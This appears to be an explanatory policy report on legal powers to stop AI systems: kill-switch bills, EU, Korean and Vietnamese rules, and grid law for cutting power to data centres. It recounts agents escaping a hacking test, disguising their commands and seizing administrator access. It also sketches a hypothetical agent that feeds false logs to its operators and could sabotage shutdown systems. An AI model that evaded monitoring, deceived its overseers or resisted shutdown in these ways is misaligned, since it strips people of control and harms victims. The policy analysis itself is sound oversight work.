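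Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. US electricity law already provides for emergency orders, and the AI Kill Switch Act would do the same for AI, with an appeal process. Kessler told Congress that the June order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) carries out such assessments. On August 3, five senators asked the administration for its standards, a way for companies to rebut its evidence, and criteria for lifting restrictions (U.S. Senate, 2026).

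### What it took to bring the models back

Some organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Perez considers this a structured reopening based on evidence. The evidence was a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. The company promised the government earlier access to some future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

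If the classifier blocked exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that whatever gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and repeated attempts should be easier to notice. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming.

Testers could measure how well this fix worked, but it covered only one technique, and a patch for the latest jailbreak may leave similar ones open. Anthropic thinks no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so Fable might never have come back if the government had insisted on perfect resistance.

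Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Under their draft, the rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would take, and how easily others could learn the technique. A government could use such a scale to halt a model when a jailbreak scores above a certain level, and to let the model return once a repair has brought the score down. Since developers are writing the scale for their own products, somebody else should probably do the scoring.

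A similar condition would be harder to set for an agent that had misbehaved on its own. Testers can enter the same jailbreak a thousand times and count how often it works, but they may be unable to recreate the circumstances that led to an agent's behaviour.

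## Laws and bills that say who may stop an AI system

In June 2026 officials used export law against Anthropic because no US statute names an official who can order a company to stop a running AI system. On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to fill that gap. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes the bill as a response to both events, but it may not apply to either.

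The EU, Korea and Vietnam already have binding rules on stopping AI systems. California is considering such rules, and the British government has refused to create a power of this kind.

### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would give the power to stop an AI system to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. A company would be covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

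The bill does not make clear whether its revenue test applies to each model separately or to a company's large models taken together. The drafters presumably meant the latter. If the test applies to each model separately, the law would not cover most new models in their first year, when people know least about them. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it earned nothing from that model in 2025.

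A company that only publishes its model's weights for others to download might also fall outside the definition. The Secretary could change that, since under the bill the Secretary must consider how companies release their weights. But the duty would be hard to meet, because a company cannot shut down copies that other people run on their own machines.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. A backup could matter a great deal to the pharmacies whose agents order insulin overnight. An older model might make more mistakes with the orders, but the pharmacies would still receive some insulin.

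### From an incident to an order

Before giving an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

1. The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
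3. It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The second kind requires a disaster, but the third and fourth require no harm. Under a literal reading, a coding agent that skips a test and tells a monitoring program that it ran the test has caused a covered incident. A Secretary who wanted to act would therefore seldom lack grounds. The main restraint is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The skipped test might justify suspending one account, but it would hardly justify withdrawing the model from everyone.

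A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of how it has been running), notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA would then verify compliance, for example by audit or on-site inspection. This is a sound arrangement, similar to how a grid coordinator checks on her own orders. Perez notes that no other American proposal requires companies to preserve the weights and telemetry. Without them, investigators might be unable to find out why the model misbehaved.

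The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal, so a company could spend a week offline without getting an answer. It can also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order if it files within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. The Texas electricity companies waited more than three years for a final ruling on the emergency price.

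Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. A year of disobedience would therefore cost at most $7.3 billion. A developer that earned more than that each year from the model would lose more by obeying than by paying the penalty. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue. Few companies would defy a judge, but a lawsuit takes time.

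One exception seems to be a drafting mistake. The bill does not count a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a report with a missing page. But if the Secretary orders a shutdown, the shutdown mechanism fails because of a software bug, and the company repairs it three weeks later, the company could argue that it never broke the law.

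### Would the July break-in have counted?

The bill excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a hacking test, so the exclusion might protect OpenAI. The text Lieu published is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the drafters were probably not thinking of agents escaping a test.

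OpenAI could argue that the agents never left the test, because it had started them, given them tasks and was still scoring their work. The Secretary could reply that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's servers were not. The Secretary would probably have the better argument, because developers need to provoke bad behaviour safely without triggering a government order each time, but that need does not extend to letting agents attack somebody else. Still, the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company facing these penalties would have good reason to litigate.

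California has better wording in SB 53, a 2025 law that requires developers to report critical safety incidents. One type of incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls. The law excludes only deception within "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking of assigned programs, not an escape. The federal bill would more clearly cover the break-in if it used similar wording.

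If the exclusion did not apply, the break-in would probably qualify as a covered incident. Concealment would be easier to prove than the other grounds, since METR found transcripts in which agents had disguised the commands they were running. Nobody died, and $100 million in damage might be hard to prove. OpenAI could also argue that the agents were pursuing a goal it had given them, passing the test, by means it had not intended.

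The bill would still have helped little in July. An order has to go to the company responsible, and nobody knew until July 20 that OpenAI was responsible. The bill also gives a covered company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. Counting from July 20, OpenAI's report would have been due on August 4, six days after it shut down the last version of the model it had found in use. By contrast, a transmission operator must tell its reliability coordinator when its monitoring tools have been down for 30 minutes. SB 53 gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

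The Secretary also has to wait until an incident "has occurred". The bill mentions a "credible risk" of an incident, but only in describing the milder measures that companies might have to be able to take. California's utilities, by contrast, can switch off a power line before a fire starts. Under this bill, an official with good evidence that a model was about to cause a disaster could not act until it did, unless the model had already hidden something, resisted a shutdown or pursued a goal of its own.

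The bill fits the June case even less well. Officials feared that people would misuse Fable 5, and their evidence came from researchers testing its safeguards, the kind of activity the bill excludes. The model had not resisted anyone or hidden anything. An official with the same fear would probably have to use export law again, although the bill's sponsors criticise the Commerce Department's use of it as awkward.

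### An order with no end date

The bill does not say how long an order lasts or how a company can get permission to restart. If a company repairs the fault on the tenth day, the deadline for asking the Secretary to reconsider has already passed. The company can describe the repair to the Secretary, who need not reply, or go to court, where the judges would probably ask whether the order was justified when the Secretary issued it. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating, and the next company would have to do the same.

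Congress could require each order to state what the company has to show before it can restart. That would also force the Secretary to decide what the problem was.

The bill also does not protect a company from customers who sue over a shutdown. A court would probably accept the Secretary's order as at least a partial defence, much as the Texas utilities benefited from ERCOT's orders. But a company that shut down its own model a day earlier could not cite an order. The bill could therefore give a nervous company a small reason to wait, even though early shutdowns are the ones worth encouraging. The bill also would not compensate customers if the order was a mistake.

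### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which is already law, requires companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to design them so that the person overseeing a system can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then come to a halt "in a safe state", which the Act does not define. Standing still is usually safe for a robot arm, but an agent that stops halfway through paying a company's staff may leave half of them without wages, and nobody may know who has been paid.

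Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend its own use of a system and inform the supplier and the regulator if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used according to its instructions. Perez points out that the supplier writes those instructions and that the deployer gets no independent means of discovering the risk. The suspension also leaves the system running for every other customer.

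National regulators can require a company to withdraw or recall a system, and a recall can include disabling it. If a system breaks the rules, the company has at most fifteen working days to fix the problem, after which the regulator must act itself. The European Commission has a similar power over the general-purpose models on which many systems run, backed by fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But no public authority can press the stop button or order somebody else to press it. The existing powers come from product safety law, and they suit faulty consumer goods better than an agent that must be stopped within hours.

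The Act can also move responsibility to a company that is less able to act. Suppose a recruitment firm puts its own name on a high-risk hiring system that another company built and still runs. The recruitment firm legally becomes the system's provider and must make sure that people can stop it. The original company owes the firm information and technical help, but Perez notes that the Act directs this help at proving that the system meets the rules, which is different from stopping it.

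Not all of this applies yet. According to Perez, regulators' powers over systems that are risky or lack the right paperwork took effect on August 2, 2026. Articles 14 and 26 were due to take effect the same day, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A European deployer may therefore not yet have a legal duty to suspend a dangerous agent.

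### Korea, Vietnam and the count of forty

Since 2020, Korean law has allowed the head of any central government agency to request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Whoever receives the request must comply unless there is good cause not to. This resembles the duty to obey emergency commands on power grids, although "good cause" is much vaguer than the short list of exceptions to that duty.

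In practice the Korean power may be weak. Under this law, the technology minister can recommend that companies build a shutdown function but cannot require it. A newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how such a function might work. A company could therefore receive a valid request and have no quick way to carry it out. Since any agency head may make the request, each could also assume that another will. Grid rules avoid this by giving each area one reliability coordinator.

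Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and suppliers must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The authorities can also order a suspension or recall. Perez considers this the most complete division in any national law he examined.

| Law or bill | Who decides | Trigger | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
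| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | US Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Anything from one account to the whole system |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | That person's judgement | The running system |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer | Reason to think that normal use may present a risk | The deployer's own use |
| Korea's 2020 provision | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The system or the service |
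| Vietnam's AI law | Developers, suppliers and state agencies | A serious incident | The system |

Perez searched forty laws, government orders, technical standards, international principles and company policies for stopping rules. Only seven contain a binding one: the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's law and California's AI Transparency Act. Three of the seven, one each from the EU, Korea and Vietnam, target a system in operation. The Chinese rules mainly let regulators suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct illegal content or other violations. California's law requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has modified a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

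The figure of seven out of forty slightly understates how much the law covers. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which deal with one narrow problem, and several others are voluntary standards or company policies that could not bind anyone. Without those groups and the international documents, fifteen national and regional instruments remain, including all seven binding rules. It is more worrying that none of the forty explains how to halt an agent at several points at once or gives a full account of when it may start again, and this result does not depend on what Perez chose to count.

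In their own policies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI promise to delay or withhold a model in certain circumstances, but Perez finds no commitment to build a way of stopping one that is already running. A pause in development may also be only partial. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached the company's most dangerous level of hacking ability. It isolated the model and paused the work that did not meet stricter security controls, but development continued.

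### California tries again

In 2024 California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a large model completely, including its training and every modified version they controlled. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would do this and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

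Two years later, Newsom revived the idea. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he acted because of alarm over incidents involving rogue AI. His executive order of September 18 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to speed up recent laws on AI oversight, according to *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'* (2026). Companies could eventually be required to have an emergency shutoff. Five days later, the governor named four advisers, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) describes the shutoff as one of the proposals under consideration, along with independent inspectors inside AI companies.

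The order therefore does not let anyone in California stop an AI system. Incident reports that developers make under SB 53 go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the law does not specify what the office should do with them. An office that learns of a dangerous agent but can neither stop it nor order anyone else to is in much the same position as AEP in 2003, when it could see FirstEnergy's lines failing.

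### Other proposals in Congress

Feldgoise and colleagues link to two more federal proposals for AI kill switches, Senate bill S. 5417 and legislation from Representative Kean. They note that some current proposals would let officials order a shutdown, while others would only require companies to be able to carry one out. People use "kill switch" for both, so the difference is easy to miss. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut down AI systems. It is less clear from the poll whether voters want a cabinet secretary to decide when to use that ability.

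Other bills focus on the period before release. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Neither was law by December 4, 2026, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force.

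Approval before release would not have prevented the July break-in by itself, because OpenAI was still testing the attack's most active model internally. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed the warnings in May and June if someone had shown them the right records. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for what their models do to third parties without being told to. That would give developers a financial reason to stop an agent early, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not.

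### Why the British government refused

In early September 2026, members of the House of Lords, the upper house of the British Parliament, called for a kill switch as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The Cabinet Office, which leads on AI safety, rejected the idea on September 11, saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model in Britain would not prevent its misuse elsewhere. Parliament can still debate the proposal but is unlikely to pass it without the government's support, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC.

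The government is right about the most extreme case. If an American company lost control of an extremely capable system, cutting off British users would not restore control. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the same point to the BBC. But many possible emergencies are smaller. If agents in British hospitals began deleting appointments, cutting them off in Britain would protect British patients wherever the developer was based. A British order could also reach a copy running in a British data centre, which an American official might be unable to reach.

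Britain also depends on other governments' decisions. The June order cut off British users along with everyone else, and the British government had no say in it. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, reports a call for British firms to rely less on foreign technology. Doing so would reduce that danger but take years.

In November a House of Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists the lack of any power to restrict or halt AI deployment as one of ten critical gaps. It also acknowledges that American and Chinese firms, which are outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models.

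On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. The first of the four guardrails he proposed in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) is that people can tell when AI is going wrong "and step in". His call is consistent with the September refusal, since he is seeking an international answer to what the Cabinet Office had described as an international problem. But the announcement gives nobody in Britain the power to step in, and it is unclear who would hold that power. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that no single body coordinates AI regulation in the country.

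### Forged orders, weak evidence and lost services

Any mechanism that can switch off a widely used model is an obvious target. An attacker who controlled it could disable thousands of businesses at once, or stop the agents that guard a company's network just before breaking in. The AI Kill Switch Act would add less of this danger than its name suggests, because the government would order the company to shut down a model rather than do so directly, and companies can already shut down their own models, as Anthropic did in June.

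The bill would add a new way to deceive companies, though. In June, Anthropic received its 90-minute deadline by phone, hours before the written order. A criminal could make a similar call, and a frightened employee might obey it. The bill has no equivalent of the grid's rules for spoken instructions, but CISA could give each company a short list of officials and a second channel for confirming an order.

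Officials may also act on weak evidence, or use a safety order to punish a company they dislike. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, on what and when. The June order made these concerns more concrete, because the government was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time and gave no reasons in its letter.

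The bill deals with part of the problem by requiring the Secretary to consult two other officials, report to Congress and defend the order in court if the company sues. But the two officials serve the same president, the report has no deadline, and the Secretary need not show the company any evidence. The bill also defines an incident broadly enough to cover fairly ordinary misbehaviour. Letting a court suspend an order too readily would be dangerous in a real emergency. A better safeguard might be to let the order take effect at once but require the Secretary to give the company the evidence, in confidence, within a day or two.

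A stop can also do harm by cutting off services that people rely on. The bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, but only when writing the rules on what companies must be able to do. The order itself must be proportionate to the incident, but this requirement doesn't mention the harm the stop would cause. California requires a utility to identify the dangers of cutting power before doing so, and Congress could easily add a similar duty here. Users would also learn of the order only after it was given, so a hospital might find out around the time its agents stopped working.

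Supporters of the bill reply that a reliable way to stop AI would make people more willing to use it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, says "Brakes are the reason cars go fast". This is a persuasive argument for requiring a shutdown mechanism, since a hospital would presumably prefer an agent that its supplier can stop. It is less persuasive for government shutdown orders, because after June some foreign customers trusted American models less on the grounds that the US government could switch them off.

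The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) dismisses the idea as science fiction. It describes a scenario in which a rogue AI is attacking air traffic control and has changed the passwords on its own servers, locking out its developer. The July agents went some way toward this when they took administrator control of some of OpenAI's machines. In the article's scenario, an order to the developer would achieve nothing, and somebody else would have to act, such as the owner of the servers or the utility that supplies their electricity. Perez finds that no AI law in force covers the servers an agent runs on, their chips or their power supply, and that the AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't cover them either.

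## Cutting electricity to an AI data centre

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could cut power to a building that houses a dangerous AI agent both lawfully and quickly, even though utilities disconnect customers every day, usually over unpaid bills. They place this measure last in their ladder of responses.

The argument concerns a moderately dangerous agent running on identifiable machines, the case in which cutting the power seems most likely to work. It does not depend on the worst imaginable emergency, in which officials might ignore the legal obstacles.

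### An agent on rented servers

In one example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model and adapts it for commercial hacking work. The firm runs the resulting agent on leased machines in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies keep their servers. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware.

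Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates more credentials under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the defenders. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong because the agent supplies false logs.

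The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not help here, since its orders would go to large developers and this developer cannot reach the agent. The best outcome would be for the building's owner to switch off the firm's machines, which the owner's contract may well allow when a tenant breaks the law. But the owner would have to believe the hospitals over a paying customer whose records look clean, and that customer could sue if the hospitals were wrong.

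If the owner refuses or cannot be reached, officials might turn to the utility. Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut power could fail. For example, the agent's machines may be hard to find, the site may have backup power, and it may be unclear what the law says or which institution should act.

Finding the machines may take days. Powerful AI systems run across several computers, so there is "no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). The hospitals would see which network addresses the attacks came from, but these might belong to other victims whose computers the agent was using. The firm's rental invoices would show which building the machines were in, but investigators would first have to identify the firm. OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

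Colgan and colleagues warn that the agent could also interfere with the order by compromising the computers people would use to carry out a shutdown. In their example, it has already broken into utilities. A utility that suspected this would do better to send somebody to open the switch by hand.

Even if cutting the power stopped the agent, it could also stop a lot of unrelated work. Suppose the agent runs on ten racks (the cabinets that hold servers), each drawing 100 kilowatts, for a total of 1 megawatt in a building that draws 60. If the utility can disconnect only the whole building, about 98% of the load it cuts will be for other people's work, possibly including record-keeping for the hospitals the utility is trying to protect.

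### Why a court order looks more realistic

If no company will act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues see a court order as the most practical way to force a shutdown. They consider cutting grid power a weak fallback at best.

A judge can target a shutdown much more precisely than a utility can. She can order the building's owner to switch off ten specific racks, along with any backup supply that feeds them, and to keep the disks as evidence. The other tenants would keep their power.

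Courts have done something similar before. In March 2011, Microsoft used a court order to have servers seized in several American cities. These servers controlled Rustock, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. But Microsoft had filed its lawsuit about five weeks earlier and could rely on the servers staying where they were.

Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) warns that an AI agent could copy itself elsewhere in the time it takes to get a court order and disconnect the data centre. Federal judges can grant a temporary order within hours, without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause irreparable harm. Gathering the evidence would probably take longer, because the firm's logs contain none and the applicants would have to piece the case together from the victims' records. They would also need to keep the application secret, because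 an agent with access to a few hundred organisations might read about it in somebody's email.

Building codes in much of the United States also let a local official have a building's electricity disconnected if there is an immediate danger to life. These codes were written for hazards such as faulty wiring, and a judge might doubt that they cover a building that is safe to be in. As Heatmap explains, electricity law makes no provision for computers in one building suddenly endangering people thousands of miles away.

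### Section 202(c) and the power to keep electricity flowing

The main federal emergency power over electricity is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935. Congress originally gave the power to a commission, and the Secretary of Energy now holds it. The Secretary may use it during a war, or after determining that there is an emergency caused by a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, power stations, lines, fuel or water, or "other causes". The Secretary can act without notice, a hearing or a request.

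In an emergency, the Secretary may require temporary connections between facilities, and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity. These remedies all make electricity flow. The phrase "other causes" widens the range of emergencies but does not add disconnection to the remedies.

A government lawyer might argue that the power to direct where electricity goes includes the power to direct it away from a data centre. That argument would be fair in a shortage, when sending more to hospitals leaves less for everyone else. It is much weaker when there is plenty of electricity, because cutting off the data centre would not supply anyone else.

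The Energy Department's rules further weaken the argument. In 1981 the department defined an emergency as an "unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy", and a rogue agent in a well-supplied building does not fit that definition. The rules, which PJM (2024) reproduced in a briefing, apply to organisations that own or operate equipment for generating, transmitting or distributing power. A data centre with its own generators might qualify, but the Secretary could then order it to run them, when the hospitals need them shut down.

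In 2015, Congress protected anyone who complies with a 202(c) order from liability under environmental law, even if a court later overturns the order. Without this protection, a coal plant that ran extra hours on the Secretary's orders could be punished for exceeding its pollution limits. The protection would not help a utility much if it cut off a data centre, because the likely lawsuits would come from the building's tenants and would not be about pollution.

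### Section 215A and attacks on the grid

Congress also added section 215A in 2015 to deal with cyberattacks, physical attacks and solar storms that threaten the grid. Once the President identifies a "grid security emergency" in writing, the Secretary of Energy may order the emergency measures he or she judges necessary to protect or restore the most critical parts of the grid.

| | Section 202(c) | Section 215A |
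|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Energy | The President identifies the emergency and the Secretary gives the orders |
| Trigger | War, a sudden rise in demand, a shortage or "other causes" | An attack on the grid or a solar storm, either under way or imminent |
| What the Secretary may order | Connections, generation, delivery, interchange and transmission | Measures needed to protect or restore the reliability of critical parts of the grid |
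| Time limit | 90 days if the order may conflict with environmental law, renewable | 15 days, renewable if the President confirms the need in writing |
| Protection for those who comply | Environmental law | Environmental law and the Federal Power Act, but a court may still hear claims of gross negligence |

Section 215A fits the example better than 202(c) does. The U.S. Code lets the Secretary issue an order to any "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure, and a data centre that draws power from the high-voltage grid is arguably a user. The order can require more than the supply of electricity. If the agent were about to disrupt the control systems of the utilities it had broken into, the Secretary could perhaps order the data centre to switch off the agent's machines and their backup power. The danger need only be imminent, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would make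 the Secretary of Homeland Security wait until an incident had occurred.

Two difficulties remain. A cyberattack counts under section 215A only if it is a "malicious act", which seems to require an intention to do harm. The firm could argue that nobody told the agent to attack a utility and that software has no malice, and it is hard to predict whether a court would agree. The more basic difficulty is that section 215A does not apply if the agent attacks only hospitals and not the grid, however many patients are in danger.

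Neither section therefore seems to let the government disconnect a customer for reasons unrelated to the grid. But Congress could copy parts of section 215A into a law about AI. Section 215A requires the government, where practicable, to give temporary access to relevant classified information to key staff at the companies it orders to act. A rule like that could have helped Anthropic's engineers in June 2026, when they had only verbal evidence of the flaw they were supposed to fix. The section also provides a way for companies to recover substantial costs they prudently incurred in obeying.

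### A 90-day order that lasted 450 days

The Energy Department has recently tested the limits of section 202(c). On May 23, 2025, it ordered the utility Consumers Energy to keep open the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which was 63 years old and due to close the following week. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) reports that the utility had already bought a gas plant to replace it and that state and federal regulators had approved the plan. MISO, the regional grid operator, had not asked for help.

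Officials had used the power more cautiously before, issuing only seven orders between 1944 and 1977. They refused a utility's request to use it in response to the oil embargo of the 1970s. A federal appeals court agreed that section 202(c) was for temporary problems and that dependence on foreign oil was a continuing one. In its 1981 rules, the Energy Department told utilities to solve their long-term problems themselves. From 2000 it issued orders for hurricanes, heatwaves and the 2003 blackout. Nearly all lasted less than 90 days, and each followed a request from a utility, a state or a grid operator.

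When the first Campbell order ran out, the department issued another. It issued the fifth on May 19, 2026, and that order ran until August 16. Michigan's attorney general challenged it (Nessel, 2026). Together, the five orders covered 450 days. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) lists similar orders for coal plants in Washington state, Indiana and Colorado. Klass and Owen note that some of the plants the department ordered to stay available could not generate electricity.

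The orders are expensive. Klass and Owen used the utility's financial filings to put the losses at Campbell at $135 million by the end of 2025. According to Canary Media, the utility's lawyer told an appeals court in May 2026 that the net cost so far was $43 million, while opponents of the order gave much higher estimates. It is unclear why the figures from the utility's filings and its lawyer differ so much. Electricity customers will probably pay most of the cost.

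The Energy Department argues that the shortage is real even if it has not arrived. *DOE plays out worst-case scenarios for US grid* (Behr, 2025) describes a study in which the department warned that parts of the mid-Atlantic and Great Plains could face hundreds of hours of outages. The department also warned that the United States would lose the race for leadership in AI unless it slowed the closure of old plants and built new ones faster. Officials are therefore using section 202(c) partly to keep AI data centres supplied. Acting early makes some sense, because a utility cannot quickly reopen a coal plant once the workers have left and its coal contracts have ended.

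The wording of section 202(c) also partly supports the department. It expressly allows the Secretary to act unprompted, so breaking with past practice was not unlawful in itself. An increase in demand has to be "sudden", but that word does not clearly apply to a shortage. Opponents can point to the word "temporary". Michigan and several environmental groups argued in court that the Secretary may use the power only when an emergency is imminent and there is no alternative.

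Farah (2026) reports in *Judges question coal plant emergency orders* that the three judges who heard the case on May 15, 2026 seemed sceptical of the order. According to S&P Global, they pressed both sides on how to define an energy emergency. The opponents seem to have the better case on the Campbell plant. Even after the department issued the first order, MISO said that its region had enough electricity for the next year. If the department expects a shortage several years from now, states and FERC have time to deal with it through their ordinary procedures.

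Courts are poorly placed to stop repeated orders like these. The hearing on the first Campbell order took place about nine months after it expired, and the department issued its fifth order four days later.

A power to shut down AI systems could become routine in the same way. An official might take a model offline for 90 days on good evidence, then renew the order because the company had not proved that the model was safe, or because keeping it offline suited some other policy. A time limit does little to prevent this if the same official can renew the order on the same evidence. Section 215A requires the President to agree to each renewal, but the President also appoints the Secretary who wants it. The power would be harder to abuse if each renewal required new evidence, or if the second required a judge's approval, though a judge might let an order lapse while the danger remained.

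### Switches that Texas is building for other reasons

Some of the means of cutting power to a data centre are being introduced regardless of concerns about AI agents, because AI uses so much electricity. Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires users of at least 75 megawatts that connect to the grid from 2026 to have equipment that lets the utility cut their demand during load shedding. The Spokesman-Review reports that the bill's supporters hope to avoid deadly blackouts like those of 2021, and that regulators spent part of 2025 working out the details with the industry.

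Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals on AI for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. Senate Bill 6 has almost the opposite weakness. The largest new sites will have a switch that the utility knows how to use, whereas FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 could open few of the necessary breakers from the control room. But the law is meant for emergencies on the grid, so ERCOT would have no reason to use the switch if an agent were attacking hospitals. The 60-megawatt building in the earlier example would also be too small for the law to cover.

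Other regions have found it harder to adopt such measures. Particle News' *States and Grid Operators Advance Emergency Cutoffs for AI Data Centers* describes a PJM proposal not to guarantee service to some new data centres in an emergency. Technology groups and several governors objected. Kyrylenko's *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (2026) reports that in October 2026 federal regulators rejected a plan to make data centres bear more of the burden of shortages.

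Some data centres may also avoid the grid. Reason's *Data Centers Use Lots of Electricity* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would exempt companies supplying electricity to large users from federal regulation, as long as they did not connect to the wider grid. A data centre with such a supplier would have no grid connection to cut, but a judge could still order the supplier or the building's owner to switch the data centre off.

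### When data centres disconnect themselves

Grid operators are also worried about data centres that leave the grid without being told to. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) cites one such case in Virginia, the loss of more than 3,000 megawatts of data-centre demand. That is twice what FirstEnergy would have had to cut to save Cleveland from the 2003 blackout. Losing so much demand at once pushes up the grid's frequency and voltage.

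NERC issued an alert about computing loads in 2026. An alert lets NERC require grid companies to report what they are doing about a danger, but NERC cannot enforce the steps it recommends the way it enforces its standards. It also does not regulate most data centres. Owens argues that policy should deal with how data centres behave on the grid as well as what they cost other customers.

If a utility tried to stop an agent by abruptly disconnecting a data centre that draws 1,000 megawatts, it could disturb the supply to everyone else. The utility should warn its reliability coordinator and, if possible, reduce the load in steps. That would take longer, and the agent might notice the first step.

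### Why the servers would stay on

When a data centre loses its grid connection, batteries take over within a fraction of a second. They usually last only a few minutes, but diesel generators start within that time, so the servers keep running. Owners pay for this equipment because even a brief interruption could stop the work of thousands of customers.

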